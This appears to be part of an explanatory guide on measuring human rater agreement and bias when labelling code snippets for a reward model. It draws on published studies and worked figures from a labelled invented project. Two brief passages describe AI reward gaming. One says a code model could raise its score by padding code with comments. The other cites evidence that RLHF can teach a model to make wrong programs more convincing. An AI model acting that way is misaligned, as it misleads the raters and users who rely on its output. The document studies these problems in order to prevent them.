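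*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) builds a statistical model that separates these causes and applies it to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had labelled whether the second sentence followed from the first, then reviewed the labels and the reasons for them two months later. Differences between sentence pairs accounted for a variance of 0.55 in how often people departed from the consensus, compared with 0.09 for differences between people and 0.05 for differences between rounds. Most of the variation the model could trace therefore came from hard sentence pairs. This version of the model counts any departure from the consensus as an error, and code probably leaves more room for taste than logic does.

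*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* gives an example of disagreement that is probably due to taste. Two Python functions calculate the same Fibonacci numbers, but one has a comment on nearly every step. Three experts scored the pair 5, 1 and 1 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the version with fewer comments) to 5 (strongly prefer the version with more). They scored it only once, so we can't tell whether their preferences were stable.

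### A readable-or-not question for 390 programmers

Sergeyuk and colleagues ran the survey closest to quick good-or-bad voting, in which 390 programmers judged 120 AI-written Java snippets. Each programmer judged about seven snippets, or roughly 23 votes per snippet. They filled in the 12-part checklist before saying whether the code was readable, so that everyone would start from a common idea of readability.

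Raters using the checklist didn't agree much. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for many raters and missing votes, was 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.04 among beginners, 0.10 among intermediate programmers and 0.16 among advanced ones, so agreement rose only slightly with experience.

The majority called 93 snippets readable and 16 unreadable, and the researchers discarded the 11 with close votes, such as six to five. This made sense because they wanted to compare automatic readability metrics with a clear human verdict. A team training a reward model should keep such snippets, at least in its test set. Otherwise the model will look more accurate than it would be on ordinary code.

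### What a lopsided sample does to kappa

Part of the low agreement comes from the ratio of 93 to 16. Suppose that two raters make independent mistakes and are equally accurate on good and bad snippets. Their raw agreement depends only on their accuracy, but their kappa also depends on how many of the snippets are good:

| Each rater is right | Raw agreement | Kappa, 50% good | Kappa, 85% good | Kappa, 95% good |
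|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 82% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

In this simple model, raters who are right 75% of the time have an agreement score of about 0.14 on a sample with 93 good snippets for every 16 bad ones, and 0.25 on an evenly split sample. The skew therefore lowers the score, but agreement would have been weak even without it.

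Agreement was similarly low even in a sample deliberately chosen to include both readable and unreadable code. In *Toward Reusable Science with Readable Code and Reproducibility*, Bahaidarah, Penumaka and colleagues (2021) collected ratings from 1 to 10 on 100 snippets of R, a language for statistics. The average rank correlation between two raters was only 0.20. Unfamiliarity with R may partly explain this, since 56 of the 68 raters had never used it.

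Raw agreement, by contrast, looks too high when most snippets get the same label. Sergeyuk and colleagues tested the readability formula from Posnett and colleagues, which classified 118 of the 120 snippets as readable. It must have matched the raters' majority verdict on about 84% of the snippets that had a clear one, but its correlation with that verdict was −0.036 because it missed all 16 snippets that the majority judged unreadable.

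A better approach is to report agreement on good and bad snippets separately, as *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* recommends:

positive agreement = 2 × both good / (2 × both good + disagreements)

negative agreement = 2 × both bad / (2 × both bad + disagreements)

The two raters in the earlier example, with a kappa of 0.19, agreed on "good" 670 times and on "bad" 70 times, and disagreed 260 times. Their positive agreement is 84% and their negative agreement is 35%.

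Some statisticians prefer to replace kappa with Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends it when more than about 60% of cases get the same answer. If *q* is the average share of "good" votes, then

AC1 = (raw agreement − 2*q*(1 − *q*)) / (1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*)).

For the same two raters, AC1 is (0.74 − 0.32) / 0.68 ≈ 0.62. Agreement on the same data can look very poor or fairly good depending on the statistic. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) had groups of four graders assess students' Java programs, and most grades were high. For readability, alpha averaged 0.05, while AC2, the version of AC1 for graded scales, averaged 0.64.

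AC1 is a poor guide for a team that needs to identify bad code. Two raters who vote "good" on a random 80% of snippets, without looking at them, agree 68% of the time and get an AC1 of 0.53. If two raters both approve 90 of 100 snippets and each rejects a different five of the other ten, AC1 is 0.89 and kappa is −0.05. The low kappa is informative here because the raters haven't agreed on a single bad snippet, although *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* treats such low values as a paradox.

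The usual verbal labels for kappa don't help much. Landis and Koch called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged these bands were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the bands don't apply to AC1.

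### Ten developers from one company

A smaller study seems to show that the right raters can agree well. Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, had ten Java developers at the software company JetBrains rate the same 30 AI-written snippets from the earlier survey. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and about 0 when their scores are unrelated. It was 0.78 for readability, 0.81 for code structure and 0.67 for naming.

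The researchers suggest that the developers agreed because they had all worked on the same codebase. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of developers from different companies. The researchers also suspect that missing votes affected the earlier result, since each programmer saw only a few of the 120 snippets. This explanation is weaker because alpha allows for missing votes. Random gaps make alpha less precise but don't bias it towards zero.

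A likelier explanation is that 0.78 and 0.14 measure different things. An intraclass correlation can describe either a single rater or the average of the whole group, and the researchers don't specify which they calculated. If 0.78 is the reliability of an average of ten ratings, the figure for one rater is

0.78 / (10 − 9 × 0.78) ≈ 0.26.

The ten developers also used a five-point scale, while the 390 programmers could only answer yes or no. Reducing ratings to two answers discards information, which lowers the correlation between raters. If opinions follow a bell curve, the developers' correlation of 0.26 would fall to 0.17 if the cutoff split the ratings evenly, and to 0.13 if 85% of them counted as readable. The 0.14 from the earlier survey of the 390 programmers is between these values, which suggests that the two groups agreed among themselves about equally.

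If 0.78 instead described a single rater, these developers would be far more consistent than the people in Buse and Weimer's or Dorn's studies, whose ratings correlated at only about 0.5 with the average. The 0.78 alone is therefore not a good enough reason to recruit from a single company.

The same arithmetic also makes the larger survey look less bleak. If one vote has a reliability of 0.14, the average of 23 votes has a reliability of

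(23 × 0.14) / (1 + 22 × 0.14) ≈ 0.79.

Individual raters can agree poorly while the average of their ratings is still fairly stable, meaning that another 23 programmers would rank the snippets in much the same way.

### Seventy professionals on whole Java classes

Professionals also disagree when they rate whole classes. For *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset*, Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2020) collected 1,976 ratings from 70 professionals, including software quality analysts and engineers. The final dataset covers 519 Java classes, each in its own file and with at least three valid ratings. The experts rated their agreement with five statements, about readability, understandability, complexity, size and overall maintainability, on a four-point scale. The researchers rejected a binary question because they believed experts don't see quality as binary.

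In 73% of 2,872 pairs of ratings for the same class, the two experts differed on at least one of the five statements. That figure is high partly because they had five chances to differ. Experts who agreed on each statement 77% of the time, independently, would differ on at least one just as often. The differences added up to more than five points, an average of over one point per statement, in 17% of pairs, and to more than ten points in about 1%.

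Some of this disagreement probably came from differences in judgement rather than carelessness. In 24 cases, two experts gave the same answers on the four specific statements but differed on overall maintainability, which suggests they weighed the same observations differently. Two experts gave one class almost opposite ratings. Its variable names explained little but its documentation was good, and it contained both simple and complex methods, so the researchers could find arguments for either view.

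Within one company, only 9.9% of pairs differed by more than five points. This is some evidence that colleagues agree more, although no other group in the study showed this effect. The colleagues may also have known the kind of software they were rating.

To find a consensus, the researchers used the Dawid-Skene method with starting weights based on each rating's speed and consistency. They discarded ratings given far faster than average and reduced the weight of those that were slightly fast. A rating started with no weight if it contradicted itself, for example by calling a class maintainable but also unreadable, unclear and complex. The consensus was positive for 78% of the classes. TUM's *Machine Learning Assisted Software Maintainability Assessments* also describes using the average distance between one expert and the consensus as a human baseline for a prediction model. A team could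 judge its reward model in the same way.

Discussion can also bring experts closer together. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, had five senior engineers rank eight snippets by how hard they were to understand. Over three anonymous rounds, the engineers read summaries of each other's views and revised their rankings until they reached a consensus. Some disagreements must have been open to argument, though some engineers may have given way to the group. When 44 students rated the same snippets, their ratings correlated only weakly with the engineers' ranking. The time students took to answer questions about what the code does was the measure that best matched the engineers' ranking.

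### Whether raters agree with themselves

*Personalized Code Readability Assessment* tried to predict individual developers' ratings, with poor results, and then examined whether the ratings themselves might be the problem. It drew 384 random pairs of different snippets from each of two collections, Buse and Weimer's and Scalabrino and colleagues', with both snippets in a pair rated by the same developer. Two authors independently judged whether there was any rational explanation for the two ratings, even one they disagreed with. Preferring the snippet with vaguer names still counted as consistent, but rating one snippet "readable" and the other "unreadable" when they were alike in every relevant way did not. A third author settled disagreements, which occurred on 6% of the pairs in the first collection and 15% in the second.

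They found contradictions in 32% of the pairs from Buse and Weimer's collection and 23% of those from the other. The share of individual ratings that were wrong could be lower. If one wrong rating is enough to make a pair contradictory, and wrong ratings occur independently, error rates of about 18% and 12% would produce those figures.

No developer rated the same snippet twice, so this is not a repeat test either. The researchers may have missed good reasons for some ratings, which would make developers look more inconsistent than they are. Real lapses could also go unnoticed, because almost any pair of ratings has a possible explanation when the snippets differ in many ways. In the published example, a developer called one snippet neutral and a similar one readable, and a binary question might have hidden that difference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) has a comparable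 weakness, because it looks for people who gave scores at least 15 points apart to chatbot conversations that were similar but not identical.

Messer and colleagues tested whether graders would give the same code the same grades twice. Their 28 graders, all experienced student programmers, each marked 40 first-year Java assignments in two batches, and the second batch secretly included one assignment from the first. On average, the two readability grades for that assignment differed by 1.36 steps, where a step is the distance from A to A−, and the two correctness grades differed by 1.79. Of the 22 graders who didn't notice the duplicate, only one gave it the same grades both times for all of correctness, elegance, readability and documentation. In interviews, 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently.

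The graders agreed with each other more on correctness (alpha 0.22) than on readability (alpha 0.05), but each was less consistent with their own earlier grades on correctness. Stable personal tastes in readability would explain this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak because each grader graded only one assignment twice, and the assignments were whole programs rather than short snippets.

Other evidence suggests that people reverse their judgements most often when the options seem close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 59% of those where they had first called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the strong preferences for testing.

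Repeat votes can also be used to monitor raters without penalising them for their taste. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares checking raters against an expert with checking them against their own earlier labels. In its calculations, checking raters against their own labels works better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when opinion is almost evenly divided.

### What to calculate for the invented project

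Besides its nine votes per snippet, the invented project has 450 repeats, ten from each rater. The team can analyse the votes as follows:

1. Calculate how often two different raters disagree. Nine votes make 36 pairs, of which 20 disagree after a five-to-four split and none after a unanimous vote. Average this over all the snippets.
2. Calculate alpha, positive agreement and negative agreement from the same pairs.
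3. Calculate how often raters reverse their own votes on the 450 repeats.
4. Subtract the reversal rate from the disagreement rate. The difference is the disagreement that comes from stable differences between raters, whether in taste or in strictness.
5. Compare reversals on clear snippets, where at least seven of the *other* eight raters agree, with reversals on the rest.

If different raters disagree on 42% of pairs of votes and 52% of all votes are "good", alpha is about 0.16, positive agreement is 60% and negative agreement is 56%. If raters also reverse their own votes on 135 of the 450 repeats, or 30%, stable differences between raters account for the other 12 percentage points of disagreement.

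Suppose that 100 of the repeats are on clear snippets and that raters reverse 14 of those, compared with 121 of the other 350. Carelessness should affect both groups, so the 14% is a rough estimate of it. The overall reversal rate is 30%, and the remaining 16 points probably come from borderline snippets or from faults that are hard to see in ten seconds. With only 450 repeats, each of these figures could be off by several points. If raters remember their first votes, carelessness would look rarer and taste more important than they are.

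| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Raters reverse themselves about as often as they disagree with others | Treating disagreement as noise or borderline code, with no need to model individual raters |
| Raters repeat their own votes but disagree with others | Fitting the Rasch model, and keeping vote shares if strictness doesn't explain the splits |
| Many reversals on clear snippets | Longer looks, shorter sessions, or dropping the raters responsible |
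| Reversals mostly on split snippets | Keeping those snippets with soft labels, after experts check some for hidden faults |
| High positive but low negative agreement | Expert review of the "bad" labels before training on them |
| High agreement on everything | Fewer votes per snippet, but only if the labels also match careful ones |

Votes with an alpha of 0.16 can still be useful when combined, because the average of nine has a reliability of about 0.63. Raising that to 0.80 would take 21 votes per snippet. The invented team decides not to buy more votes. Instead, it fits the Rasch model to adjust for strict and lenient raters, keeps the vote shares for training, and pays its three careful programmers to examine a sample of the snippets that split the raters, with no time limit.

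## Biases that push all raters the same way

A shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction. For example, if all nine raters like code with plenty of comments, more votes only repeat that preference. When just one rater misreads a line, the other eight votes will probably outweigh the mistake.

### How a bias can raise agreement

Suppose that half of a project's snippets are good, half have comments, and good snippets are no more likely than bad ones to have them. Here is how unbiased raters would compare with raters who favour comments:

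| | Unbiased raters | Raters who favour comments |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" votes on good snippets with comments | 70% | 90% |
| "Good" votes on good snippets without comments | 70% | 40% |
| "Good" votes on bad snippets with comments | 30% | 60% |
| "Good" votes on bad snippets without comments | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy of one vote | 70% | 65% |
| Kappa between two raters | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy of the majority of nine | 90% | 63% |

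The bias lowers each rater's accuracy by only five percentage points, but it doubles kappa because the raters now agree about comments. A team that looked only at agreement would prefer the biased raters, even though the majority vote of nine raters is right less often than a single vote.

A reward model would then learn the bias as if it were quality. Checking whether a snippet has comments would predict 87% of the majority labels, while knowing its true quality would predict only 63%. Testing the model on held-out labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because those labels come from the same raters. The code-writing model could raise its score by adding comments to all its code.

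A bias does this damage only when it favours some snippets over others. If raters are equally harsh on all code, the share of "good" votes falls, but the snippets stay in much the same order.

### Comments, length and layout

It is quicker to read a comment about what code is meant to do than to work out what the code does, so a confident comment can hide a bug. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, removed the comments from some of their AI-written training examples partly because comments can make faulty code "sound right".

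Even useless comments may raise a snippet's rating. In *The Role of Method Chains and Comments in Software Readability and Comprehension*, Börstler and Paech (2016) prepared versions of five Java methods with useful comments, with comments that only repeated the code, and with none. They asked 104 students to rate the methods' readability from 1 to 5, with no time limit. The ratings averaged 2.95 with useful comments, 2.67 with useless ones and 2.52 with none. Useless comments raised the average by about a third as much as useful ones did, although their 0.15-point increase is small enough that it could be chance.

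The students then filled in missing parts of the code, and their accuracy was almost the same for all three versions. This suggests that comments changed how readable the code seemed without changing how well people understood it. But FORRT's replication record for *The Role of Method Chains and Comments* lists a 2024 repeat of the experiment as a failed replication. The repeat found that comments affected comprehension.

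There is better evidence that comments raise ratings. In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts*, Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) varied which Python answers had comments in an imitation of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and asked 91 people to rate the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 7. Answers averaged about 5.5 with comments on separate lines, 5.0 with comments at the ends of lines, and 4.3 with none. Some of this preference is reasonable, since people go to Stack Overflow for explanations.

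Comments can also affect whether people use code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers attempt a JavaScript problem and then gave them an AI-written solution. The programmers reused more of the solution when it had comments, whatever their expertise. However, ChatGPT wrote the commented and uncommented solutions separately, so the code itself may have differed too.

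The evidence on length is less consistent. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes a randomised trial at a machine-learning conference in which people rated reviews of papers more highly when they were padded with useless text. But Börstler and Paech found no significant link between a snippet's size and its perceived readability, and in Buse and Weimer's collection, line and character counts had slight effects in opposite directions. A team therefore can't assume that raters favour either long or short code.

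According to Dorn, blank lines were the strongest positive feature in Buse and Weimer's model. This is only a correlation, and programmers who use blank lines well may also write better code. The invented project's formatter already removes most differences in layout, but the team needs a rule for blank lines inside functions, which many formatters don't change.

### Scores and hints

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020), in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, tested this with 43 students and three Java methods of similar difficulty. Each method had a made-up difficulty score beside it, where 10 meant very hard to understand. One group always saw a 4 and the other always saw an 8. The students worked out what each method would return for several inputs, then rated its difficulty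 from 0 to 10.

The three ratings totalled 15.4 on average in the first group and 20.8 in the second, a difference of 1.29 standard deviations. The two groups scored the same on a combined measure of speed and accuracy on the questions. If the totals follow a bell curve and a binary question put the cutoff halfway between the two averages, about 74% of the first group would call the code easy, compared with 26% of the second.

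A hint can shift ratings even if people see it before the code. In *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022) told some of their 256 participants that an expert system had rated the next method 3 or 8 out of 10 for difficulty. Among students who saw the harder of two methods, the average rating was 4.7 after a hint of 3, 5.3 with no hint and 6.2 after a hint of 8. The pattern was less clear for the easier method, which got its highest average rating from students who saw no hint. Overall, the hint had a much smaller effect than the real difference between the methods (standardised coefficients of 0.17 and 0.42). Professionals seemed as susceptible as students, but only 50 took part.

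Figl and colleagues showed half of their participants a vote score of 10, 3 or 0 beside each answer, and found no significant anchoring effect on helpfulness ratings. This may be because the vote scores were not on the same scale as the ratings, whereas the difficulty scores in the other experiments were.

The crude readability metric that the invented team used to choose snippets could anchor raters' votes. If raters saw each snippet's score, their votes would probably follow it, and the reward model would learn to copy the metric. The team should therefore hide the metric and other raters' votes, and give everyone the same written instructions. Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin warn that even a time limit may suggest to raters how hard the code is. The team uses the same limit for every snippet, so it should mostly affect the overall share of "good" votes.

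If the team can't avoid giving raters a hint, it can test whether the hint changes their votes by showing it to a random half and comparing the two halves' votes on the same snippets.

### Order and tiredness

Contrast with the previous snippet can bias a rater's vote, and tired raters may become harsher or stop looking for faults. There is little evidence of either effect in ratings of code. Figl and colleagues randomised the order of their answers and found that position made no significant difference, but each person saw only three answers to a question. Buse and Weimer found no sign of tiredness in a rough check.

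Because the invented team shuffles the snippets for each rater, any effect of order is closer to random noise, which more votes can reduce.

The team can still check for tiredness by comparing each rater's first 50 votes with their last 50. With 45 raters, that is 2,250 votes at each end, enough to detect a change of about three percentage points in the share of "good" votes. If the share drops from 56% to 50%, for example, sessions should be shorter. The team can check for contrast by comparing votes on a snippet when it followed a clearly good one with votes on the same snippet when it followed a clearly bad one.

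### Familiar languages and styles

Familiar code is easier to read, so raters with the same habits may all mark down an unusual style. Börstler and Paech wrote every name in their snippets in camelCase, such as `userName`. Readability ratings differed significantly between students who preferred that style, those who preferred underscores (`user_name`) and those with no preference. Students with more programming experience rated the snippets more readable and also filled in more of the missing code correctly, so part of the effect of familiarity comes from understanding the code better.

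The code features that affect ratings also depend on who is rating. Dorn found that operators and literal numbers helped to explain students' ratings, while people with industry experience gave more weight to whitespace. Labels from only one group would therefore reflect that group's preferences. Raters from several kinds of workplace are less likely to share preferences, though they may all still dislike a library that none of them has used.

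To test whether style affects the ratings, the team could rename the variables in 50 Python functions from `user_name` to `userName`, leaving the behaviour unchanged, and show the two versions to different raters. A large drop in "good" votes would show that raters care about the naming convention. This preference isn't necessarily a fault if the project's model writes Python, because underscores are the usual convention and the model's users will expect them.

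### Labels that describe the author

When raters know little about a snippet, they may judge it by what they know about its author. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four snippets. Each snippet carried two random labels, one for whether its author was junior or very senior and one for whether the author had used AI.

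The engineers rated the same code as better written, more readable and more secure when they thought a senior engineer had written it. The overall difference was about 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a snippet from 50% approval to about 56%. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. Nearly all of the engineers (98%) used AI to write code.

An AI label may matter more where AI is less common. In an experiment with 1,026 engineers, reviewers rated an author's competence, rather than the code itself, 9% lower when they believed AI had helped to write an identical Python snippet (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025, *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*). Butler and colleagues, summarising work by the same group, report that the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools.

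Reviewers express more distrust of AI-written code than the Microsoft result would suggest. In the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 65% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 61% said they needed more evidence before approving them. But respondents were describing their usual habits, and AI-written changes may need more checking, so the survey can't show that they would judge identical code differently if they believed an AI wrote it.

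An AI label can also change how people read. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026, *Same Scrutiny, More Time*) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written Python, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The practitioners looked at the labelled code longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex, but their eye movements did not suggest a more thorough inspection. The study did not measure whether they found more faults or reached different verdicts.

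Asking raters whether a label influenced them is a poor test. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the author's picture, but only 2% reported doing so. A better test is to attach random labels to some snippets and compare the votes.

The remedy is to hide all author information, including names and "generated by" notes in comments. Raters will probably not reliably guess whether a person or a machine wrote the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-written code without help.

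### Whether haste makes these biases worse

None of these effects comes from an experiment that gave people only a few seconds per snippet:

| Bias | Time available in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Comments | No limit for Börstler and Paech's students, and up to ten minutes for Li and colleagues' programmers |
| Anchoring | No limit in the 2022 experiment, where people took about four minutes on average |
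| Order | People read and rated the answers at their own pace |
| Familiar style | No limit for Börstler and Paech's students |
| Author labels | Up to ten minutes per file in Khojah and colleagues' study, and written reviews of prepared snippets on a study website at Microsoft |

Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin even excluded people who took less than 20 seconds, which is twice as long as the invented project allows.

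Haste could strengthen a bias, because raters have less time to look past the comments and layout, or weaken it, because they may not have time to read the comments or notice a label. The earlier pilot can help show which happens, since it collected votes on the same snippets at five time limits. If comments attract more "good" votes at 5 seconds than at 40, haste probably strengthens that bias. With 100 snippets, the pilot would detect only a large difference.

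### A regression on length and comments

The invented team first checks how closely its 9,000 votes follow two surface features. It fits a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a "good" vote (the logit of its probability, as in Wong and Tan's weights). Length is the number of lines, and comment share is the percentage of those lines that are comments. The invented result is

log-odds of "good" = constant − rater threshold − 0.20 × (length / 10) + 0.35 × (comment share / 10).

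Take a 20-line function without comments that a particular rater would approve half the time, so its log-odds are 0. Adding five lines of comments makes it 25 lines long with a comment share of 20%. The log-odds change by

−0.20 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 2 = +0.60,

which raises the chance of approval to 65%.

The team should calculate the margin of error from the 1,000 snippets, not the 9,000 votes, because all nine raters of a snippet see the same comments. It should also test how well length and comment share alone predict the majority labels on snippets left out of the regression. Always answering "good" would be right on 55% of them. If the two features reach 64%, a reward model that reaches 66% may have learned little beyond those features.

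But the regression can't show that comments caused the votes. Careful programmers may write both better code and more comments, which would make raters look biased when they aren't. Programmers also tend to comment their most complicated code, which could hide a real bias.

### The same code with different comments

To find the cause, the team has to change the comments without changing the code. A few weeks later, it invites the 45 raters back and shows each of them 30 snippets they have already judged with comments. Ten are unchanged, ten have no comments, and ten have comments that only repeat the code. At ten seconds per snippet, with two-second pauses, this takes six minutes.

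That makes 450 votes on each version. The team has chosen the snippets so that each set received 270 "good" votes, or 60%, the first time. The invented results are:

| Second version | Changed from good to bad | Changed from bad to good | All flips | "Good" votes the second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68 | 67 | 135 | 60% |
| No comments | 117 | 54 | 171 | 46% |
| Useless comments | 90 | 63 | 153 | 54% |

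Raters flipped 38% of their verdicts when the comments were removed, but they also flipped 30% when nothing had changed, so the 38% greatly overstates the effect of comments. Random flips should go both ways about equally, as they did for the unchanged snippets. If the 171 flips without comments were random, between about 72 and 99 of them would usually be from good to bad, but 117 were. Removing the comments therefore lowered the share of good verdicts by about 14 percentage points.

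Useless comments restored eight of those 14 points, so more than half of the benefit seems to come from having any comments at all. Each of these shares could be off by several points, so the team should repeat the test on more snippets before relying on the exact split.

The same method works for other features. The team can add or remove blank lines, or pad a function with needless intermediate variables, and see which way the verdicts flip.

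### Deciding which features to remove

Some surface features are part of readability. A comment explaining why a function skips the first record can save the next reader an hour, and a blank line between two steps makes both easier to find. If the team removed every visible feature that influenced votes, the reward model would have almost nothing left to learn.

To decide whether a feature should influence the votes, the team can ask whether the code would be better if the code-writing model produced more of it. If the answer isn't obvious, the team can show some programmers code with the feature and others the same code without it, then ask both groups what the function returns. The feature deserves some influence if it helps programmers answer faster or more accurately, but probably not if it only raises ratings.

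| Feature | Would more of it improve the code? | What the invented team does |
|---|---|---|
| Indentation and spacing | No, because a formatter sets them anyway | Formats every snippet in the same way |
| Comments that explain the purpose | Often | Keeps them |
| Comments that repeat the code | No | Adds copies with useless comments to the training data, with the same labels as the originals |
| Length | It depends on the task | Keeps the natural length, and checks that padding doesn't raise the reward model's scores |
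| Clear names | Yes | Keeps them |
| Displayed scores and author labels | They aren't part of the code | Hides them |

Removing all comments before voting would be simpler, but it would discard useful information. Liu and colleagues remove them by default when they test judgements of correctness, efficiency and security, because comments don't change any of those. The invented team also wants to know whether people would be content to maintain the code, and about six of the 14 points in its test seem to come from what the comments say.

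## What a quick look at a snippet cannot show

Even an unbiased rater can judge only what is visible in the snippet during the time allowed. This invented Python function reads well:

```python
def moving_average(values, window):
    """Return the average of every run of `window` consecutive values."""
    averages = []
    for start in range(len(values) - window):
        run = values[start:start + window]
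        averages.append(sum(run) / window)
    return averages
```

Suppose the loop in a moving-average function stops one step too early, so the function always leaves out the last average. Given the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 and a window of 2, it returns 3 and 5 instead of 3, 5 and 7. Many raters would probably still vote "good" within ten seconds if the names are clear, the first line explains the purpose, and the loop is short.

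The function is also slow, because it adds up each window from scratch. With a million values and a window of 1,000, that takes about a billion additions. A running total, which adds each value that enters the window and subtracts the one that leaves, would take about two million steps. A single test would reveal the bug, and timing the function on a long list would show how slow it is, but a rater who only reads the code has to work through the loop to find either problem.

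### Careful comparisons of correctness, speed and security

More time doesn't fully solve the problem. Liu and colleagues had 18 software developers compare pairs of Python solutions to the same task for their benchmark, CodePrefBench. Three developers judged each pair, each taking an average of 7.8 minutes. About 95% of the team had more than two years of programming experience, and 43% rated their Python skills as advanced.

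The researchers knew the right answer for each pair. For correctness, one solution passed a large set of tests and the other failed. For efficiency, they counted the processor instructions each solution used. For security, an automatic analyser had found a weakness in one version but not the other.

The majority of three scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security, where guessing would score 50%. A tied pair counted as half right, so the scores are easier to interpret with the ties separated out:

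| Attribute | Pairs | Score | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 207 | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

The developers' security score is close to what guessing would give because they judged the two versions equally secure on 73.9% of the pairs. When they did choose, they usually picked the secure version. On efficiency, they judged few pairs equal but picked the slower solution in about one pair in five.

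A good-or-bad question has no option for a tie. A rater who doesn't notice a security hole will vote on whatever else is visible, such as the names or the layout, and the label won't show that the rater missed the hole.

Some of the security ties may have been reasonable, because the analyser's verdict doesn't hold for every use of the code. One pair compared SHA-1, an older way to compute a short fingerprint of data, with the safer SHA-256. SHA-1 is a poor choice for digital signatures, but it does little harm in a program that only looks for accidental duplicates among its own files.

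Other mistakes are harder to defend. In one pair, all three developers preferred the version with a security flaw. Both versions looked up a running program by its id number, but the preferred one passed the id through a command shell, so anyone who controlled the id could add a command of their own. The other version prevented this by starting the lookup tool directly.

They also missed details in the task requirements. One task involved counting lower-case letters, and all three overlooked the word "lower-case". In another, they struggled to tell two solutions apart because one was wrong only when the input was zero. A rater in the invented project would be worse off, because they would have no task description to check the code against.

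The developers' confidence was little guide to these problems, so a team can't rely on raters to flag the faults they have missed. The developers reported very high confidence in 31.8% of correctness judgements, 19.2% of security judgements and 11.3% of efficiency judgements, and high confidence in the rest. They were very confident more often about security than about efficiency, even though they saw no difference in most of the security pairs.

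Developers spent an average of 6.8 minutes on correctness, compared with about nine on efficiency and security. Their notes suggest that they did best on correctness partly because they could test the programs by hand. The 84.9% for correctness therefore reflects testing as well as reading.

Three developers at 7.8 minutes each take 23.4 minutes per pair, enough time for 140 ten-second votes. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $6.10 per pair, using California's minimum wage. The developers could also use the differences between the two solutions to decide where to look, which raters of single snippets can't do. Scores for ten-second judgements of one snippet would probably be lower.

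Faults that raters miss matter more once a model is trained on their votes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model to win the approval of people with limited time can make its wrong programs more convincing.

### Letting voters run the code

If reading isn't enough, a team could let people try the code before they vote. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that does this. A visitor asks for a program, two unnamed AI models each write one, and the site runs both. The visitor can click through the results, edit the code and run it again before choosing the better program. The site shows both results at the same time so that people don't favour the faster model.

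In five months the site collected more than 14,000 conversations. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two rounds and in which the code had run. In one of their examples, a user asked for a photo gallery. Both models wrote plausible code, and it was hard to tell which was better by reading it. When the programs ran, one produced an attractive grid of pictures and the other clearly fell short.

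The study has no group of people who voted on the same programs without running them, so it can't show how many votes changed because people ran the code. The closest evidence comes from 15 AI models used to predict the votes. The best model matched 59.7% of votes when given only the code, and the best matched 66.2% when also given the output and screenshots. Of the 15 models, 13 improved with the added material. This suggests that voters responded to things that are hard to see in the code. It doesn't show that running the code made their votes more correct, because the votes of people who had watched the programs run would be easier to predict from the same evidence either way.

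To check the votes, Zhuo and colleagues gave 470 randomly chosen conversations to two experts, each with more than five years of programming experience. The experts didn't see the original votes. They ran all the code, tried out the results and had up to ten minutes to choose.

| Comparison | Same choice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original voters and first expert | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| Original voters and second expert | 86.0% | 0.72 |
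| The two experts | 83.2% | 0.67 |

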